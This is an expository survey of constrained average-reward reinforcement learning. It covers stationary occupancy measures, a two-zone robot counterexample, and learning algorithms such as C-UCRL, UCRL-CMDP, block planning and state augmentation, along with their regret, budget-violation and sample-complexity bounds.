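Some agents never start over, such as a wireless transmitter that has to save power while keeping its packet queue short, or a robot that works in a warehouse all year. Such an agent maximises its long-run average reward per step, and the budget α limits its average cost per step. Rewards, costs and transition probabilities no longer depend on the step. T is the total number of steps the agent takes while learning, and regret and violation are signed totals of the rewards and costs it actually receives.

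### The stationary occupancy measure

Let q(s,a) be the long-run fraction of steps in which the agent is in state s and takes action a. These SA numbers form the stationary occupancy measure, and the linear program for a known model becomes

maximise Σₛ Σₐ q(s,a) · r(s,a) over q, subject to

- budget: Σₛ Σₐ q(s,a) · cᵢ(s,a) ≤ αᵢ for i = 1, …, I
- flow: Σₐ q(s,a) = Σₛ' Σₐ' p(s|s',a') · q(s',a') for every s
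- total mass: Σₛ Σₐ q(s,a) = 1
- non-negativity: q(s,a) ≥ 0 for every s and a.

The flow condition requires the agent to leave each state as often as it enters it. The planner recovers a policy from q as in the episodic case. The program is smaller than the episodic one by a factor of H, but it has no start condition, so the solution doesn't depend on the agent's current state.

### When the policy misses the plan

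Suppose a robot can work in a busy zone, where each step earns 1 and causes 1 unit of wear, or in a quiet zone, where each step earns 0.2 and causes none. Switching zones takes one step, which earns nothing and causes no wear. The budget is 0.5 units of wear per step.

In the program's solution, the robot spends half of all steps working in each zone and never moves between them, for an average reward of 0.6. This satisfies the flow condition because the robot neither enters nor leaves either zone. But under the recovered policy, the robot stays wherever it starts. It either works in the busy zone and causes 1 unit of wear per step, twice the budget, or works in the quiet zone and earns an average reward of only 0.2.

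The robot can come close to the plan by leaving its current zone with probability 1% at each step. It then earns an average reward of 0.594 per step and causes 0.495 units of wear. Smaller probabilities bring the reward closer to 0.6, but no stationary policy (one whose action probabilities never change) reaches it. The robot can reach 0.6 with a policy that changes over time, working n steps in each zone in turn and increasing n every round.

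Three assumptions about the dynamics recur in this literature, each weaker than the one before:

- In an ergodic MDP, every stationary policy keeps visiting every state, without a fixed rhythm.
- In a unichain MDP, the process has only one group of states to settle in under any given stationary policy.
- In a weakly communicating MDP, some policy leads from any state to any other, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good.

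In a unichain MDP, the recovered policy attains the planned averages exactly. The two-zone robot's MDP is weakly communicating but not unichain, because a robot that always stays put remains in whichever zone it starts in. If each action had a 1% chance of doing the opposite, every policy would visit both zones, and the recovered policy would attain the planned averages exactly.

*Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* describes geometrically what is lost under the weakest assumption. Without the budget, the program's feasible set is a polytope. Stationary policies attain all its interior points and corners, but can miss other points on the boundary. An unconstrained problem always has an optimal corner, so the missing points don't matter. A budget can move the optimum to the middle of an edge, as in this example, where it lies halfway between "always busy" and "always quiet".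 The paper proves that the program still gives the right optimal value and that strong duality holds.

### The cost of changing policy

The program describes the long-run behaviour of a single policy, so it leaves out the time the process needs to settle after a change of policy. Suppose the two-zone robot alternates between two policies, one that goes to the busy zone and works there, with a long-run reward of 1 per step, and one that does the same in the quiet zone, with a long-run reward of 0.2. The average of the two is 0.6. If the robot holds each policy for n steps, it spends one of them moving and earns 0.6 × (1 − 1/n) per step on average. That is 0.594 for n = 100, 0.54 for n = 10, and 0 for n = 1, because the robot then moves at every step.

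Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2020), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, bound this loss for problems where the distribution over states converges geometrically to its long-run limit under every policy. If the distribution after t steps is within Cρᵗ of that limit, each change of policy loses at most C(1 + ρ + ρ² + …) = C/(1 − ρ). An episodic learner can replan before every episode because the reset returns it to the start, but a learner without resets has to change its policy rarely or by small amounts.

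### C-UCRL: known transitions, unknown costs

The learning problem is easiest when the agent knows the transition dynamics and only has to learn the rewards and costs. Zheng and Ratliff (2020), in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a Mars rover with well-understood dynamics on unexplored terrain. Their algorithm, C-UCRL, solves the average-reward program using the upper confidence bound for each reward and cost. Because the transitions are known, C-UCRL doesn't need the large penalties that made DOPE so cautious.

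C-UCRL also needs a safe baseline that keeps visiting every state-action pair. In round k, it runs the baseline for h steps and the newly planned policy for (k − 1)h steps, so K rounds take about hK²/2 steps. Only the baseline is certain to visit every pair, so k rounds guarantee on the order of k visits to each pair and confidence intervals of width about 1/√k. Treating h as a constant, the planned policy loses about 1/√k per step for roughly k steps in round k, or about √k in total. Over K rounds this adds up to about K^(3/2), which is on the order of T^(3/4) for T total steps.

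According to the paper, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy C-UCRL runs has a long-run average cost within budget. This guarantee is weaker than staying within budget at all times. If moving between zones caused wear and working did not, each of the two policies the robot alternates between would cause no wear in the long run, but switching between them at every step would cause constant wear. C-UCRL changes policy only about √T times because its rounds grow longer.

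The proof also has gaps. Zheng and Ratliff assume only that the process settles into one long-run pattern under the baseline, but they use the same property for the planned policies. In the two-zone robot example, C-UCRL would eventually plan to stay put in both zones, so the robot could get stuck in the busy one. Zheng and Ratliff also assume that the pessimistic program has a solution in every round. In practice, they suggest running the baseline until it fits the pessimistic budget. The regret theorem also reverses a condition on h. As printed, it puts an upper limit on h, but the proof needs h to be long enough for each baseline run to cover every pair.

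### UCRL-CMDP: unknown transitions

Singh and colleagues study the opposite case, where rewards and costs are known but transitions are not. Their algorithm, UCRL-CMDP, extends UCRL2 by choosing the occupancy measure and a plausible model together, subject to the budgets. According to *Provably Efficient Exploration in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), this joint optimization becomes computationally inefficient even for moderate problems. That is true of the program as Singh and colleagues write it, but OptCMDP's change of variables turns it into a linear program with S²A unknowns.

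The algorithm keeps each policy for T^(1/3) steps, so a run of a million steps uses 10,000 policies for 100 steps each. If each policy lasts T^x steps, switching policies adds about T^(1−x) in total to regret and violation, and random variation in how often each policy visits each state adds a term of order T^((1+x)/2). These two terms are of equal order at x = 1/3, where expected regret and violation are both of order T^(2/3).

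Singh and colleagues assume only a unichain MDP, but their bound is proportional to the longest expected time that any policy takes to get from one state to another. This can be infinite unless every policy visits every state, so the result effectively covers ergodic problems. They don't require any slack in the budgets. They also prove that for every algorithm there is a problem on which

expected regret + Σᵢ λᵢ · (expected violation of budget i) ≥ 0.015 · √(DSAT),

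where λᵢ is the optimal price of cost i and D the diameter. The proof replaces the budgets with these prices and applies the lower bound for UCRL2's unconstrained setting. No algorithm can therefore keep both regret and violation below order √T in general.

In simulations, a transmitter with room for six packets had to use as little power as possible while keeping its average queue below 4.5. Over 100 runs, UCRL-CMDP kept both regret and constraint violation low. An earlier actor-critic method, which adjusts a policy and a Lagrange multiplier together, exceeded the queue limit by a wide margin.

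### Why the square-root rate is harder to reach

UCRL2's regret proof depends on the bias of each state, the extra total reward the agent collects by starting there, relative to the long-run average. The span is the difference between the highest and lowest bias. An error in the transition probabilities can add up to the error times the span to the regret, so the span takes the place of H in episodic proofs.

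Without constraints, the span of UCRL2's optimistic plan is at most the diameter, because the planner would move from any state to a much better one. Under a budget, the agent may have to avoid the better state because its cost is too high. The two-zone robot problem has a diameter of one step, but when the robot leaves each zone with probability 1%, the reward span is about 40. Halving that probability doubles the span.

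Chen, Jain and Luo (2022) point out in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints* that two papers from 2021 applied the diameter bound to constrained plans anyway, which undermines those papers' results. Chen et al. offer two ways to avoid the problem.

For ergodic MDPs, they replace full planning with small policy updates and a price on cost. Small changes keep the settling losses low, and the algorithm never needs the span of an optimistic plan. Regret is of order √T, and a slightly tightened budget keeps total violation below a constant. That constant is of order

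t_mix⁴ · t_hit² · S³A/ζ² + t_mix⁵ · t_hit³ · S/ζ²,

plus smaller terms. Here t_mix is the time any policy needs to come close to its long-run distribution, t_hit is one divided by the smallest long-run share of time that any policy spends in any state, and ζ is now slack per step. With 10 states, 4 actions, t_mix = 10, t_hit = 100 and ζ = 0.1, the constant exceeds 10¹⁴. Violation can't exceed 1 per step, so the bound is trivial for the first 10¹⁴ steps. The learner also has to know t_mix, t_hit and the slack.

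### Planning in blocks

For weakly communicating MDPs, Chen and colleagues divide the run into blocks of H steps and treat each block as an episode that starts in the agent's current state. They solve OptCMDP's extended program for each block. This program again includes the start condition, so the plan accounts for the time the agent spends moving.

With a block of ten steps and a wear budget of 5, a robot in the busy zone either works there for the whole block or leaves at once, each with probability 1/2. Its expected wear is 5 and its expected reward is 5.9, or 0.59 per step. At the start of the next block, it plans again from its new position.

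The actual algorithm raises the block's budget from Hα to Hα plus the span of the optimal policy's cost, so that this policy remains feasible from every starting state. Each block can therefore overspend by the span and lose as much again in reward relative to the long-run average. Longer blocks reduce these losses, but they increase the estimation errors, which add up to order S√(AHT). The best block length is (T/(S²A))^(1/3), and it gives regret and violation of order

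(1 + span) · (S²A)^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

The estimation term contains H because the value of a plan may vary by up to H between states. Adding constraints that limit this variation to twice the optimal span reduces both totals to order span·S√(AT). However, the feasible set is then generally non-convex, and nobody knows how to solve the resulting program efficiently.

Both bounds assume that there is an optimal stationary policy whose averages don't depend on the starting state. Chen and colleagues cite a textbook theorem to show that such a policy exists, but the two-zone robot with a budget is a counterexample. Later papers explicitly assume that the policy exists.

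### Violation as part of the state

Dual methods avoid the non-convex program, but each change in the constraint's multiplier also changes the values the agent is trying to learn. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* uses a dual method to achieve regret of order T^(2/3) for problems with known linear features, improving on the T^(3/4) of the best previous efficient method.

Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, were the first to reach √T for both regret and violation with an efficient algorithm in weakly communicating problems with finitely many states. They add the running total of violation, z, to the state. Each step changes it to z' = z + c − α, rounded to a grid, and the agent receives the modified reward

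r + Φ(z) − Φ(z').

The penalty function Φ is zero for negative z, curves upwards at first and then rises in a straight line. Its slope determines how heavily further spending is penalized, given past overspending. The slope is bounded, so the modified reward is bounded too. Over the whole run, all the penalties cancel except the last, leaving total reward minus Φ(final z). The enlarged problem has no budget and its reward function never changes, so the agent can plan by backward induction with clipped values.

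This replaces the linear program with a very large table. The grid has about 4T^(3/2) levels, or 4 billion for a million steps, and a direct implementation takes on the order of S²A·T^(5/2) operations. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 4 × 10¹⁷ operations for the same million steps. The learner must also know the Slater margin and the spans of the optimal policy.

| Algorithm | Dynamics | Regret | Total violation |
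|---|---|---|---|
| C-UCRL | known | T^(3/4) | each policy within budget in the long run |
| UCRL-CMDP | effectively ergodic | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Small policy updates | ergodic | √T | constant |
| Block program | weakly communicating | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Block program with span limits | weakly communicating | √T, no efficient planner | √T |
| Violation in the state | weakly communicating | √T | √T |

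### How many samples a simulator must supply

Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, ask how much data a designer needs to find one good policy with a simulator. Let W be the largest span of reward or cost under any deterministic policy, and B the longest expected time that any such policy needs to reach the states where it settles. Ignoring logarithms, the number of samples is of order

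- SA(B + W)/ε² if the result may exceed the budget by ε per step
- SA(B + W)/(ε²ζ²) if it may not exceed the budget at all.

For S = 10, A = 4, B + W = 50 and ε = ζ = 0.1, these are 200,000 and 20 million. Their ratio, 1/ζ², corresponds to the H²/ζ² in the episodic bounds of Liu and colleagues, without the H² because slack is now measured per step. Wei and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for the second case among methods that sample every state-action pair equally often. Their upper bounds need an additional assumption about how much discounted values vary under each policy.

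The algorithm approximates the average with a discounted problem and alternates between planning and updating the Lagrange multipliers. It returns a mixture that draws one deterministic policy at the start and follows it forever, and its performance is compared with that of the best such mixture. This makes the two-zone robot an easy case, with B and W both equal to 1. Under the best mixture, a single coin flip determines which zone the robot goes to for good. The expected reward is 0.6 and the expected wear is 0.5, exactly as planned. Average wear across a large fleet would be close to the budget, but about half of the robots would wear out at twice the permitted rate.
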